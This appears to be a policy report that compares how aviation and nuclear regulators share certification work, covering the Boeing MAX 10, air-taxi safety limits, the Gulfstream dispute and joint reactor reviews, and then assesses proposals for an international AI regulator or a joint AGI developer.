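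EASA used the return to service to gain more influence over the MAX 10. Boeing agreed to develop a better way to detect false angle-of-attack readings, build it into the MAX 10 from the start, and add it to MAX aircraft already in service. EASA also said it would use its validation of the MAX 10 to check Boeing's improvements to its safety analyses and development methods. In an ordinary validation, EASA would leave much of this to the FAA.

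American rules now require a similar improvement. Ryan reports that 737s that receive their certificates from October 2027 must have enhanced angle-of-attack and crew-alerting protections, and that airlines must update existing MAX aircraft by October 2029. A change that a validating authority negotiated for its own market has become part of the American standard too, although Congress had its own reasons for acting.

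EASA had not approved the MAX 10 by late October 2026 and apparently had still not done so by early December. It has to complete its checks while Ryanair, Europe's largest low-cost airline, waits for the 150 aircraft it has ordered. Ryanair hopes to receive the first in January 2027. Its chief executive, Michael O'Leary, said the airline needed "the Europeans to certify it before the end of the year", as quoted by Corry (2026) in *Boeing secures certification for Max 10, what happens next?*.

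### Air taxis and the one-in-a-billion rule

An electric air taxi takes off vertically like a helicopter and cruises on wings like an aeroplane, so it doesn't fit well under the existing rules for either. The FAA and EASA had spent decades aligning their requirements for airliners, but they had to start again for air taxis and took different approaches.

In July 2019 EASA published one special condition for all such aircraft. An air taxi that carries paying passengers or flies over a city must meet the "enhanced" standard. Each type of failure that could cause a catastrophe must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour, the same limit as for large airliners. After a critical failure, the aircraft must be able to continue to a suitable landing site. For other flights with two to six passengers, EASA accepts a probability of one in 100 million per flight hour.

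The FAA first planned to certify air taxis as small aeroplanes with some extra conditions. Under its guidance for small aeroplanes, the acceptable chance of a catastrophic failure ranges from one in a million per flight hour for the simplest single-engine types to one in a billion for commuter aircraft. In 2022 the FAA decided to treat air taxis as a special class called powered-lift, and it then wrote separate criteria for individual designs, including those of the American companies Joby and Archer.

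Suppose 1,000 air taxis each fly 2,000 hours a year, or two million hours in total. Engineers have traditionally assumed that a large airliner has about a hundred possible types of catastrophic failure. The table shows how often a catastrophe would occur under each limit if every type of failure were exactly as likely as the limit allows.

| Limit per flight hour | One type of failure | A hundred types of failure |
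|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | Once in 5 years | 20 a year |
| 1 in 100 million | Once in 50 years | 2 a year |
| 1 in a billion | Once in 500 years | Once in 5 years |

Real aircraft should do better, because most failures are much less likely than the limit allows. But meeting a limit ten times stricter may require another motor controller, battery circuit or flight computer, and the extra weight shortens the range. A company that designed its aircraft to a looser standard might have to change it before EASA could approve it, even if EASA fully trusted the American test results.

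The two agencies narrowed some differences in June 2024, when EASA raised the weight limit in its special condition from 3,175 to 5,700 kilograms, bringing it close to the limit in draft American guidance. On 17 June 2025, the authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States released a joint roadmap for certifying air taxis. It aims to align their standards and make approval in one country easier to use in another, according to VAI (2025), a trade association for vertical flight.

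The roadmap came from a working group of the five authorities, so EASA's absence from it does not show that EASA refused to cooperate. Britain had already chosen EASA's special condition as the basis for its own air-taxi approvals, so the five did not share a standard when they began. If they agree on one, manufacturers will have a large market outside the EU, and EASA may find it harder to insist on its own figures.

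At a conference in Chantilly, Virginia, in June 2026, the FAA and EASA promised to harmonise and streamline approvals of advanced aircraft, speed up the introduction of automated cockpit systems and share more information about risks such as cyberattacks and interference with satellite navigation. Leaders of both agencies will review progress regularly, according to *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026). The announced commitments include neither a common failure rate nor a date for agreeing on one, so manufacturers cannot yet design aircraft around them.

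When aviation authorities disagree, they at least use the same unit, catastrophic failures per flight hour. AI regulators have no accepted equivalent, so two of them could set different standards without being able to tell which was stricter.

### The Gulfstream dispute

The FAA had certified four business jets from the American company Gulfstream (the G500, G600, G700 and G800), but Canada had not yet approved them. On 29 January 2026 President Trump wrote that Canada had "wrongfully, illegally" refused to certify the jets. He threatened to decertify Canadian-made aircraft, naming those of Gulfstream's rival Bombardier, and to impose a 50 per cent tariff on Canadian aircraft sold in the United States.

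Canada's government described the matter as unfinished technical work. On 3 February its transport department said it was working with the FAA and both manufacturers to settle the outstanding questions while protecting safety and "regulatory integrity", according to Bloomberg's *Canada Seeks to Resolve Gulfstream Dispute After Trump Threat* (2026). Transport minister Steven MacKinnon said he did not interfere in certification but had been in contact with the manufacturers.

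Later that month, the head of the FAA predicted that Canada would soon approve some of the jets. By Friday 20 February, Reuters was reporting that Transport Canada, the country's aviation regulator, had certified the G500 and G600 (Lampert and Shepardson, 2026, *Transport Canada certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800 jets after Trump spat*). The regulator certified the G700 and G800 on Monday 23 February, 25 days after Trump's post.

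The best-documented technical question concerned ice in the fuel systems of the Gulfstream G700 and G800. Jet fuel contains a little water, which can freeze at high altitude and restrict the flow to the engines. In January 2008 this caused a British Airways Boeing 777 to lose thrust and land short of the runway at Heathrow. The FAA had approved the G700 and G800 before Gulfstream had fully shown that their fuel systems work properly when ice may form, and it gave the company until the end of 2026 to do so, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026).

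Canada therefore had a plausible safety reason to hesitate over these two models. The same report does not link the fuel exemption to the G500 or G600, so it does not explain why their approval had taken years.

The timing suggests that the threat may have caused the approvals. Four certificates arrived within a month after long delays, and they let the White House claim a win, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Greenlights All Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats* (2026). But the FAA and the manufacturers were also working with Canada on the technical questions that month, and Gulfstream may have supplied what the regulator needed. Political attention may also have made officials finish faster without changing their conclusions. The two governments' public statements do not settle the question, but it would help to have records of what Canada had asked for and when its engineers were satisfied.

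Trump's claim that Canada acted illegally is doubtful on the known facts. Canada had the right to refuse a design. A delay without a technical reason might breach its bilateral commitments to the United States, but a delay over an unproven fuel system would be much easier to defend.

The threat to decertify Canadian aircraft also raised the legal question of which certificates the United States could withdraw. Only Canada, as the state of design for Bombardier's jets, can withdraw the original type certificates. The FAA could withdraw the certificates it has issued for the same designs. This would affect aircraft on the American register and new sales in the United States, but it would not cancel Bombardier's approvals in Europe or Canada.

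US law lets the FAA's administrator, not the president, suspend or revoke a certificate. After an investigation, the administrator must decide that safety and the public interest require the step, and the holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board. A president can put heavy pressure on an administrator, but Trump's stated reason was Canada's treatment of Gulfstream, not a defect in a Bombardier jet, so the FAA would have struggled to defend such an order on appeal. John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, told the Associated Press that decertifying aircraft for trade reasons would be unprecedented.

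Canada approved the jets before anyone tested these limits. The episode still gave other governments reason to wonder whether a future certificate, or the withdrawal of one, would be based on engineering judgment. An international body that approved AI models would face the same suspicion if its members could threaten each other's products. It could reduce the risk by allowing withdrawal only on stated safety grounds and giving the developer a right of appeal. Gulfstream has until the end of December 2026, ten months after Canada certified the aircraft, to give the FAA its evidence on fuel ice.

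## 2006 to 2026: attempts to share reviews of reactor designs

Nuclear regulators have usually accepted very little of another country's work, while aviation authorities argue about how much to accept. A company that wants to sell the same reactor in four countries normally goes through four complete design reviews, even if all four regulators start from the IAEA's standards.

Carson, Nichols and Mirmiran (2023), in *A Framework for International Regulatory Efficiency to Accelerate Nuclear Deployment*, put the regulator's fees for one review at about $60 million. They estimate that the reactor company spends another $180 million to $240 million supporting the review, assuming three or four dollars for every dollar of fees. Four reviews would therefore cost roughly $1 billion to $1.2 billion. These are rough figures from industry bodies that want cheaper reviews.

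The delay may matter more than the money. For a large reactor, the environmental assessment and initial licensing take five to ten years, and construction takes another six to ten. Small modular reactors are mostly factory-made and usually produce up to about 300 megawatts. Companies hope to build them in about three years, so approval could take longer than construction. Separate reviews also lead to different versions of the same design in different countries, which makes it harder for operators to learn from each other's faults.

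### The Multinational Design Evaluation Programme

In 2005 the American, French and Finnish regulators were cooperating on licensing the EPR, a large reactor from the French company Areva. In 2006 this work became the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP). It grew from ten national regulators to sixteen by 2017, including those of China, India and Russia, according to its *Phase 1 Summary Report*. The Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, ran the secretariat.

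MDEP had working groups for six reactor designs. Members shared draft findings and the questions they had asked manufacturers, and visited construction sites together. Sometimes one regulator inspected a component supplier under its own rules, joined by inspectors from other countries, who could then use any results that applied at home. By the end of 2021, members had published 39 common positions and 43 technical reports.

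None of this obliged a regulator to approve anything. The American, British and Chinese regulators discussed the AP1000, an American design, for years. Each then completed its own assessment and found the design acceptable. MDEP's members also decided not to try to make all their requirements identical, because they could make more progress by reducing differences in specific areas.

MDEP's *EPR Working Group Closure Report* (2021) describes several practical difficulties the group had. The countries' projects were at different stages, so a question that was urgent in one country might not yet matter in another. Members were short of time, and national work took priority. When their rules differed too much for a common position, they wrote a technical report explaining the differences. AI regulators could avoid being at different stages if a developer submitted a new model to all of them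 at once.

The groups for the EPR and two other designs closed in 2021. Eight regulators, including those of Britain, China and Russia, agreed to continue work on one Russian and one Chinese design under a simpler structure. MDEP's *Annual Report* (2026) covers its work up to June 2025.

### Three regulators and the EPR's control systems

A reactor has control systems that run it in normal conditions and safety systems that take over when something goes wrong. The two need to be independent, because a safety system is little use if the fault it should protect against also disables it. Finland's regulator, STUK, raised questions about the EPR's systems in December 2008, according to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems*. The British regulator followed in April 2009 and the French regulator, ASN, in October.

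On 2 November 2009 the three regulators issued the *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (ASN, 2009). They said the original design did not comply with the independence principle, because its control and safety systems had a "very high degree of complex interconnectivity". Areva and the companies that planned to run the reactors agreed to change the design. The regulators expected the solutions to be similar but not necessarily identical, and said that backup systems might differ.

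In Britain, Areva and the French power company EDF agreed to add a hardwired backup to the digital system. The regulator closed the issue in November 2010, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *EPR clears UK I&C regulatory issue*.

The national designs did not converge. MDEP's *Common Positions on the EPR Instrumentation and Controls Design* (2020) records that the Finnish, French, British and Chinese versions differed in their backup systems, their safety classifications and their rules for choosing between two conflicting commands. Some differences came from national rules, and others from customers' preferences and designers' choices. An international certificate would have removed only the differences caused by national rules.

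The regulators agreed on the principle and secured changes to the design. Areva would probably have found it harder to dismiss a criticism that three authorities had made independently. But this may not have required three complete reviews, since the British and French regulators could have started from STUK's questions.

### The industry's proposal and the comparison with aviation

The World Nuclear Association, the industry's international trade body, set up a working group called Cooperation in Reactor Design Evaluation and Licensing (CORDEL) in January 2007. In 2010 CORDEL proposed that regulators first share their assessments, then validate each other's design approvals, and finally issue an international design certificate. The last step would have gone further than aviation does, because ICAO does not certify aircraft designs.

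By 2023 the industry had lowered its aim. Carson and colleagues, who work for the World Nuclear Association and its American and Canadian counterparts, call an international certificate unrealistic in the short term because other industries have not achieved one after decades of cooperation. Their long-term aspiration is now for national regulators to accept each other's design reviews while still examining each site themselves.

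Their model is the validation of type certificates, which they say offers "sound principles for greater regulatory cooperation in the nuclear field". They also propose a "Rosetta Stone" for regulators, a guide for translating the results of one country's review into the terms of another's.

Validation suits nuclear regulators legally because the importing country keeps the final decision, but it is harder to copy in practice. The FAA and EASA handle many projects for each other every year and can correct their procedures as they go. A nuclear regulator may wait years between foreign designs, so it has far fewer chances to find out whether its counterpart's work is reliable.

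Carson and colleagues also describe an early failure in medicines regulation. In the mid-1970s, European governments introduced a procedure that gave a country four months to review a medicine that another had already approved, but it did not work that way in practice. Europe later centralised much of the work and sent disagreements to binding arbitration. This suggests that allowing regulators to rely on each other may achieve little unless they are also required to.

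### Why regulators keep the final decision

Regulators have supported closer cooperation but have not agreed to a certificate that would bind them, partly because conditions differ between sites. A reactor designed for a cold coast with few earthquakes may need changes for a warmer sea, less stable ground or a different electricity grid frequency.

Site conditions justify a national licence but do not require a country to repeat the whole design review. At an IAEA meeting in June 2022, regulators and companies agreed that an international review of designs before licensing would be useful if national regulators still assessed the site, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA initiative to accelerate deployment of SMRs*.

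National law is a stronger reason. A regulator can accept an alternative to its own guidance, but it cannot waive a legal requirement just because a foreign regulator has no such rule. Governments could change their laws, as EU members did when they gave EASA the power to approve aircraft designs. They would then have to accept that an outside body could approve a reactor their own experts doubted.

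The IAEA's *Collaborative Reviews and Effective Leveraging*, a technical guide from August 2025, warns that a regulator that relies too much on others can lose its independence and the public's confidence. Its staff may also lose the skills they need to supervise the plant for decades. The IAEA therefore expects every regulator to have enough qualified people of its own to judge other organisations' work. But it also warns that a regulator that ignores foreign reviews may miss a safety problem that somebody else has already found.

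Liability is a less convincing reason, and the IAEA's guide does not give it as one. The main international treaties on nuclear liability make a plant's operator pay for an accident, whoever approved the design. A government would still have to explain to its voters why it had let foreign officials approve it.

Unlike reactors, AI models don't face site hazards such as earthquakes, so site conditions would be a poor reason for forty countries to repeat the same tests. But national law and public trust would matter at least as much as they do for reactors.

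### The IAEA's harmonisation initiative

In March 2022, the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, announced the Nuclear Harmonization and Standardization Initiative, which has one part for companies and another for regulators. According to Fisher in *Standards for Success*, the regulators' long-term aim is a global framework with common requirements and joint reviews. Like the agency's safety standards, the framework would leave each country to make its own decision. "We're not aiming at unison, as it's impossible," Grossi said in October 2024, as quoted on the page for the IAEA's *Regulatory Cooperation Toolkit*.

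The IAEA's guide distinguishes three ways of working together.

| Form of cooperation | Rules the regulators apply | Who reaches the conclusions | Likely saving in effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative review | Each country's own | Each regulator, after discussion with the others | Modest, or even negative |
| Joint review | A common set that they agree on beforehand | One team, which divides the subjects among its members | Significantly greater with three or more regulators |
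| Use of a finished review ("leveraging") | Those of the country using it | The regulator using it | Potentially large, but not guaranteed |

A collaborative review may be more thorough than a national one, but it is a poor way to save money. It can take more work because every regulator still examines every subject and also has to attend the meetings.

The guide's six-step method is for using a finished review. Suppose a country with frequent earthquakes wants to build a reactor that Canada's regulator has already assessed. Its own regulator would proceed as follows:

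1. It checks whether the Canadian regulator has enough experience with this type of reactor for its review to be useful.
2. It compares the two countries' rules, licensing procedures and versions of the design.
3. It works out which differences matter. If Canada's requirement is stricter, it can usually accept the result without further analysis. If Canada's is weaker, it may have to do more work.
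4. It assesses whether the Canadian review is clear, accurate, complete and up to date, and in particular whether the design has changed since.
5. It sorts the information into two types. Type 1 needs a deeper review, which here would include the earthquake analysis. Type 2 needs only a minimal one.
6. It records what it relied on and why, and preferably publishes as much of this as it can.

The fifth step resembles aviation's division between basic and non-basic projects, except that the importing regulator does the sorting instead of the exporting one. This better protects the importing regulator from another regulator's mistakes, but it has to do much of the preparatory work before it knows how much work it will save.

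The United Arab Emirates had already used a similar approach for its first reactors, at Barakah, which copied a plant in South Korea. Its regulator drew on the Korean review and divided the safety analysis into 223 evaluation reports in two categories. A Korean official joined the team to help with communication. Experts on the project said the approach saved time because they had to ask fewer questions. But they lost some time to slow translations, export controls and differences between the two countries' rules. Carson and colleagues doubt that every newcomer could afford to follow the Emirates' example.

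Belarus relied more heavily on the exporting country. From 2011 a Russian technical organisation reviewed the safety of its Russian-designed plant, partly against Russian rules. Belarus also used its own experts and made the final decision. The IAEA recommends such help for inexperienced regulators. This trains them well, but a regulator that learns its methods from the exporter may miss the same problems the exporter missed.

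In 2025 and 2026 the IAEA and regulators turned the method into a toolkit. One part describes ways to deal with differences between national rules, and the other provides templates and questionnaires for the six steps. More than 25 countries have taken part in this phase. The toolkit may save a small regulator from inventing its own procedure. However, the IAEA's *Guidelines for Documenting Leveraged Information* still makes the receiving regulator responsible for its decision and for showing that it checked the other regulator's work properly.

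### Joint work on small reactors

The French, Finnish and Czech regulators spent a year reviewing NUWARD, a small reactor from EDF, early in its development. They checked six subjects for problems that might later prevent a licence. The design cooled its reactor and spent fuel pools differently from existing French plants and from what ASN, the French regulator, recommended, according to World Nuclear News' *More countries set to join Nuward SMR joint early review*. ASN could therefore plan a closer assessment before EDF had finished the design. The Dutch, Polish and Swedish regulators joined a second phase in 2023.

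In September 2025 the Belgian, Italian and Romanian regulators began a similar review of EAGLES-300, a 300-megawatt reactor cooled by molten lead. It is the first pilot project under the IAEA initiative, according to Modern Power Systems. These early reviews can catch disagreements while the design is still cheap to change. They do not give the company a licence in any country, and later design changes may make some findings out of date.

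The American and Canadian regulators have worked more closely on the BWRX-300, a GE Vernova Hitachi reactor that power companies in both countries plan to build. They agree on a work plan for each subject, receive the same documents and evaluate them separately under their own rules. They then publish a joint report with their shared conclusions and any that are specific to one country. Their staff found that they needed training in each other's rules, and that reviews slowed down when the company sent the two regulators different documents or sent the documents at different times.

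Britain's regulator, ONR, joined some of this work under a three-way agreement of March 2024. ONR's *International Collaboration on New Reactor Designs* (2025) says that the other two regulators' willingness to share their evaluations has significantly helped its own assessment, and gives the Canadian review of the BWRX-300's shutdown systems as one example. But the British government's nuclear company then chose a different reactor for its first project, so ONR was reconsidering how much more time to spend on the BWRX-300.

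ONR has had less help from other regulators with the SMR-300, a design by the American company Holtec, because it expects to be the first to give a formal judgment on it. Countries that wait for another country to do the first full review can benefit from it without paying for it. An international AI body could share the cost of a first review among its members, provided they all agreed to use the results.

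### Has sharing saved time or money?

The main official accounts of these projects do not give measured savings of time or money. MDEP reports that common positions made some additional work unnecessary, but does not say how much. The American and Canadian regulators have planned to record the hours they save by using each other's reviews.

Sharing reviews would therefore save only part of the more than $1 billion that the industry estimates for four reviews. Even with perfect cooperation, regulators would have to study differences in sites and national rules, and companies would have to explain their designs. A convincing test would compare the time and staff hours needed for a second country's review with and without access to the first country's review, for reactors of similar complexity.

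### The British-American agreement of September 2025

On 15 September 2025 the NRC and ONR renewed an agreement under which they had exchanged technical information. They now aim to complete reactor design reviews within two years and site licensing within one. According to the NRC's *U.S., U.K. Nuclear Regulators Renew, Expand Cooperation* (2025), each will lead on some parts of a review, and the other will recognise its assessment after appropriate checks. If one regulator has already reviewed a design, the other will use as much of that work as it can.

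This agreement is closer to aviation's system than MDEP was, because the regulators intend to use each other's findings, not just discuss them. But both still decide independently, and the two-year target is much longer than aviation's limit of a few weeks for streamlined validation. ONR began revising its procedures to carry out the agreement and aimed to finish in early 2026.

### The reform of the American regulator

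British reliance on American reviews depends on how the NRC carries them out, and the NRC's process is changing. On 23 May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order to reform the NRC. It called for a faster route to a licence for reactor designs that another federal department had already authorised and tested.

The NRC and the Department of Energy published an agreement on this route in November 2025. When the department has authorised and tested a design, the NRC will focus on new issues, such as later design changes, "rather than revisiting risks that have already been addressed", according to the agreement as quoted by the pro-nuclear Nuclear Innovation Alliance. In April 2026 the NRC proposed a rule for such reviews that also covers designs authorised by the Department of War, according to the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear (2026).

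Supporters say the reforms will remove duplicated work without making reactors less safe. David Wright, the NRC's chairman, said using British expertise would help "streamline regulation while maintaining safety" and support the government's wider reforms. The law firm Morgan Lewis also notes in *US Agencies Expand Cooperation to Accelerate Advanced Nuclear Development* (2025) that the NRC still licenses commercial reactors and can observe the department's reviews. Test results from a working reactor could give the NRC better evidence than calculations alone.

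Critics think the NRC is giving up too much. *Nuclear regulator signs on to streamlined reactor licensing* (Camacho, 2025) reported warnings from some scientists and former regulators that the faster route could endanger public health. Guerra and Khlaaf, in a report for the AI Now Institute, argue that the order reduces the regulator's independence. They expect political pressure to distort decisions about how much radiation risk the public should accept. They also object to attempts to reconsider, without a well-tested replacement, the principle that exposure should be as low as reasonably achievable.

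ONR signed its agreement with the NRC four months after the order, so the reforms did not stop it from seeking closer cooperation, but this does not mean it will use a particular American review. Under the IAEA's six steps, it should examine the quality of the work behind the NRC's conclusion. If the NRC had accepted the Department of Energy's analysis, ONR would have to judge that analysis too, or do its own. The department also helps companies develop and commercialise reactors, so relying on its safety findings brings back some of the conflict of interest that Congress tried to end in 1974.

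The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which supports nuclear power, recommended that the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards assess whether the NRC's reliance on another department's work is technically justified. The committee is a panel of outside experts. If it published its reasons, ONR could use them to decide which parts of an American review to accept and which to examine again.

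## 2023 to 2026: proposals to apply these arrangements to AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the creation of the IAEA was a precedent for regulating AI, according to Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. Altman also suggested an AI counterpart to the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an equivalent of the IAEA, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). The models differ in that only the NRC licenses reactors.

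In OpenAI's version, the agency would deal with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Individual countries would decide everything else, such as what an AI may say, according to Quartz.

Nuclear specialists were among the first to object. CIRSD, a think tank, named Ian Stewart and Matt Korda among those who advised against copying nuclear governance too closely. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) preferred a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses scientific research but has no regulatory role.

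### An organisation that certifies countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues drew mainly on aviation to propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries, not companies or models. Each country's regulator would license that country's AI industry. The IAIO would judge whether the country had put the international standards into law and whether its regulator could enforce them. This approach, called jurisdictional certification, closely resembles the FAA's ratings of foreign aviation authorities. The plan excludes AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

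It also draws on the International Maritime Organization, whose audits can lead ports to detain a country's ships, and on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which assesses countries' measures against money laundering. FATF examines both a country's laws and what its authorities achieve. The IAIO would probably do the same, so a government could not get certified just by passing a good law.

Trager and colleagues sketch standards that would require each country to issue three kinds of licence:

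- A licence to develop and deploy each frontier model whose training uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations, for example 10²⁴. The company would describe its data, training methods and hardware to the regulator in advance, and the company or a third party would assess the risks. The regulator would also control access to the finished model.
- A licence for each company that trains models on a large scale. The company would have to show that its systems are secure and that it has followed earlier rules.
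- A licence for each large data centre, for example one with more than 1,000 specialised chips. Its operator could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies or projects, and would have to report customers who train frontier models.

Participating countries would enforce the system through trade restrictions. They would ban products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to those countries. The ban could cover a car designed with a model trained by a company from an uncertified country, even if the carmaker was based elsewhere. Customs officers would find this hard to check, because they could not tell from a finished car which model had helped to design it.

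In a stronger version, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own law to be certified. Governments usually have to agree to punish a country that breaks an agreement, and each would rather leave that burden to the others. Here the punishment would happen by default unless governments acted to stop it. However, if one very large market left, others might follow.

Trager and colleagues propose cutting an uncertified country's AI industry off from participating markets altogether. The aviation precedent is milder, since airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States. The harsher penalty gives governments a stronger reason to comply, but it also makes a negative finding harder to issue against a powerful country.

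Countries that could not afford a capable AI regulator could ask the IAIO to examine their companies, though their own governments would still have to impose any penalties. Countries with advanced AI industries might also run their own assessments of other countries, as the FAA does. Trager and colleagues accept that these assessments could make IAIO certification less valuable.

The plan protects trade secrets mainly by keeping foreigners away from them. National regulators would see how their own companies train models, while the IAIO would see how the regulators work. This protection is incomplete because the people who write the standards also need technical knowledge. To set a sensible limit on training computation, for example, they need to know how much a company can now achieve with a given amount.

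Trager and colleagues suggest copying how the IAEA handles secret intelligence from governments, with confidentiality agreements, punishment for leaks and private briefings for the director general and a few staff. A government could also recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason for it. They expect some governments to withhold useful information anyway.

This plan has no obvious place for an international developer that no single state oversees, because the IAIO certifies the country that supervises a company. Even the IAIO's optional monitoring relies on that country to punish violations. The developer's sponsors would have to place it under the law of a host country, or give it its own regulator and have the IAIO certify that regulator.

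### Other early proposals, and what governments did

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions. The closest to a regulator is an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set standards, help countries carry them out and perhaps monitor compliance. Its precedents include ICAO, FATF and the IAEA.

Ho and colleagues leave open how intrusive the monitoring should be. Countries could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The organisation could instead audit national regulators, or inspect large data centres. To persuade countries to take part, members could make access to AI technology or computing power conditional on participation, or restrict AI imports from uncertified countries.

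The proposal compares import restrictions to the way states bar flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification. This overstates ICAO's role, because its audits do not themselves restrict flights.

*Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* (Cha, 2024) draws on the IAEA's nuclear safety regulation, which is less well known than the rest of the agency's work. Under this model, national regulators would still make every licensing decision, so an international body would have less power than public calls for an "IAEA for AI" suggest.

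Trager and colleagues wanted governments to hold a summit and then agree on the new organisation's structure within six months. AI summits followed, starting in Britain in November 2023, but they produced voluntary declarations and commitments. Several governments also set up AI safety institutes, which test models, and linked them in an international network.

The UN General Assembly later decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The panel resembles a commission to build scientific consensus, another of the options Ho and colleagues set out, and is close to what Chatham House had wanted. Governments found it easier to agree on a body that gives advice than on one that could cut off their trade.

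### Making chip imports conditional

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, posted publicly in July 2025) proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI. To strengthen enforcement, a separate Secure Chips Agreement would let countries import large numbers of the most advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified their system for regulating frontier AI.

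The agreement is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not accept IAEA safeguards. Belfield argues that chips would be easier to control than nuclear material. Some steps in making them have only one to three suppliers in the world, nearly all in the United States and allied countries. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country could not stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long.

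The controls would develop in stages. Each advanced chip would first get an identity number in a shared registry, which could start with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft. Auditors would then check samples of chips to see whether anyone had diverted them. Later chips might be able to prove their location by answering a coded message, since a chip in the wrong country would take slightly longer to reply. The agreement would withhold chips from countries outside the system only in the last stage.

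National regulators would still make the decisions about particular models. They might approve large training runs in advance, and could block a model's release until independent tests showed it was acceptably safe. The international agency would monitor projects as well as national systems, and might eventually inspect data centres. Belfield calls the difference from the IAIO a matter of degree.

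Withholding chips is a blunt way to enforce decisions about release. A government that approved one dangerous model might already have enough chips to run it, so denying it the next generation of chips would punish the government without recalling the model. The threat would work better against a country that planned to become a haven for unregulated training.

Belfield acknowledges that countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the controls, and expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China. American export controls already restrict China's access to advanced chips, so the agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access.

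### A system centred on the United Nations

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view of export controls, blaming technology blockades and rules written by "small cliques" for weakening cooperation. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, one of the two people who led the work on the report, had also helped write the IAIO proposal.

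The report suggests that the UN General Assembly authorise a global platform to set standards, coordinate governments and provide some oversight. International conventions would gradually turn its standards into obligations. The platform would borrow ICAO's system of standards, the Convention on Nuclear Safety's peer reviews and the World Health Organization's emergency procedures. In a crisis, governments would follow joint procedures that might include halting a model's deployment.

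National regulators would share testing tools and benchmark data, and countries would recognise each other's technical standards. In aviation, the FAA and EASA accept each other's findings but keep their own standards. Recognising another country's AI standards would be a bigger concession, because a government would have to accept that country's judgment of how much risk is tolerable.

The World Internet Conference and Belfield both do not clearly separate nuclear safety from safeguards. The conference's report says nuclear safety involves "rigorous inspections" and cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty for this, and Belfield describes the IAEA as monitoring the safety of power plants under safeguards. Only safeguards inspections are compulsory, so an international body with a general right to inspect AI models for safety would have a power that governments have never given the IAEA over ordinary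 power plants.

### One developer for many countries

Other writers have suggested that governments build the most advanced AI together. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a highly secure institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would require cloud companies to block large training runs elsewhere, and would restrict the supply of chips to countries that did not cooperate. The proposal cites CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as an example of states concentrating expensive equipment in one place.

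National regulators might still oversee smaller training runs outside the consortium. Someone would have to verify that MAGIC's own products were safe before release. According to *Taking control* (2023), which adopted the plan, world leaders and AI experts would decide when innovation was safe. That is a political decision at the top of the project, and the plan describes no step at which Kenya's regulator, for example, could examine a model before Kenyans used it.

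Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is more precise about who decides. It proposes a project, modelled on the satellite communications organisation Intelsat, which governments set up, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more AI companies to develop the AGI and would ban frontier training outside the project.

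Governments would vote according to their shares. The United States would have 52 per cent, the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, and countries that agreed not to train frontier models 10 per cent. Further members, including companies without voting rights, could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Deploying a model would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

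On these figures, no model could be deployed if the United States objected, because all the other members together would have only 48 per cent of the votes. The United States could not deploy one alone either. Any other founder acting alone, such as New Zealand, could easily be outvoted. The main proposal does not list a separate approval by national regulators, so to keep a model out, New Zealand would have to use its ordinary power to ban a service at home, if the treaty let it keep that power.

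The plan gives the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches for the project's data centres, which are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project. The switches would be a poor way to refuse one model in one country, since they shut down the computers that serve everybody.

Belfield also considers a joint developer, led by the United States and its allies, and compares it with private and national projects on seven criteria. In Belfield's judgment, the joint project ranks first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security, and last on feasibility. Belfield thinks a joint American and Chinese project is neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of espionage.

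*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would put the United States and China in charge of limits on AI rather than of an AI developer. A technical body would set the limits on research, development and deployment, and only those two countries could each veto its decisions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global project might become powerful relative to any single member country. A national regulator would then be trying to supervise an organisation stronger than its own government.

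| Proposal | What the international body approves | What national regulators keep | Enforcement | Main precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Countries' regulatory systems | Licences for models, companies and data centres | Trade bans on uncertified countries | ICAO, the International Maritime Organization, FATF |
| Ho and colleagues | Perhaps compliance with its standards | Domestic regulation | Possible limits on imports, technology and computing power | ICAO, IAEA, FATF |
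| Belfield | Countries' regulatory systems, with monitoring of projects | Approval of training and release | Chips only for certified countries | IAEA, Non-Proliferation Treaty |
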